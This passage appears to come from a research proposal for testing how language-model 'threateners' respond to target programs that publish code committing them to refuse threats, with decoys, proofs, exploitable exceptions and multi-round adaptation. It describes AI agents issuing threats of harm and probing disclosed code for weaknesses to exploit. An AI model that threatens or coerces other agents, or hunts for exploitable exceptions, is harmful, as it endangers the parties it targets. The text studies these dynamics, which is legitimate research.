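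|---|---|
| Showing the code cuts threats to below 40% | Refusing pays better than conceding, if conceding targets always receive threats |
| Threats stay common, and the threatener is less than 80% sure of refusal | The threatener does not understand or trust the code |
| Threats stay common, although the threatener is more than 80% sure | The threatener is not acting on its belief, so better evidence will not help |
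| Only the version with a proof reduces threats | The proof adds evidence that this threatener could not get from the code |
| The announcement works as well as the code | The threatener is taking the target's word for it |

With 100 independent games in each condition, the researchers could estimate a threat rate near 40% to within about 10 percentage points. They should vary the code and wording between games, because 100 answers to the same prompt would mostly show how the model responds to that prompt.

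If threateners also spared the program with the decoy, they would be judging it by its appearance. Under the sixteen-to-one ratio worked out earlier, if real refusers convince the threatener 95% of the time, targets that concede can convince it in fewer than 6% of cases. The researchers could test proofs similarly by attaching a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as that the program stops. If this deterred threateners as effectively as a proof of refusal, they would be responding to the presence of a proof without checking what it establishes.

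Testing the program with an exception would show whether disclosure helps threateners find weaknesses. If most models threatened just over 50 units of harm, developers should remove the exception or keep it private. If few did, the exception might still be unsafe, because a more capable model could find it later.

A fifth target could have the exception for hopeless cases described earlier. A threatener reasoning in PA could not rule out that the exception applies, but a language model might simply conclude that it does not. If models usually spared this target, the logical obstacle would matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

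**Letting both sides adapt.** In a second stage, threateners could submit their own programs and choose whether to read the target's code first. The researchers could then check whether the share that threatened without reading the code stayed below the 40% at which refusing stops being worthwhile. This stage would also show whether disclosure encourages threateners to commit to a threat before reading the code.

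The model that wrote the target's program could also be allowed to revise it over ten rounds. Some models should face an unconditional threatener, which gives them a reason to abandon refusal after their first loss of 10. If many did so, a threatener would be right to doubt any refusal rule that a model can still change.

The researchers should report the results for each pairing of models separately. If nine threateners never threatened a refusing target and the tenth always did, the average threat rate would be 10%, but a target that mostly met the tenth would lose more by refusing than by conceding.
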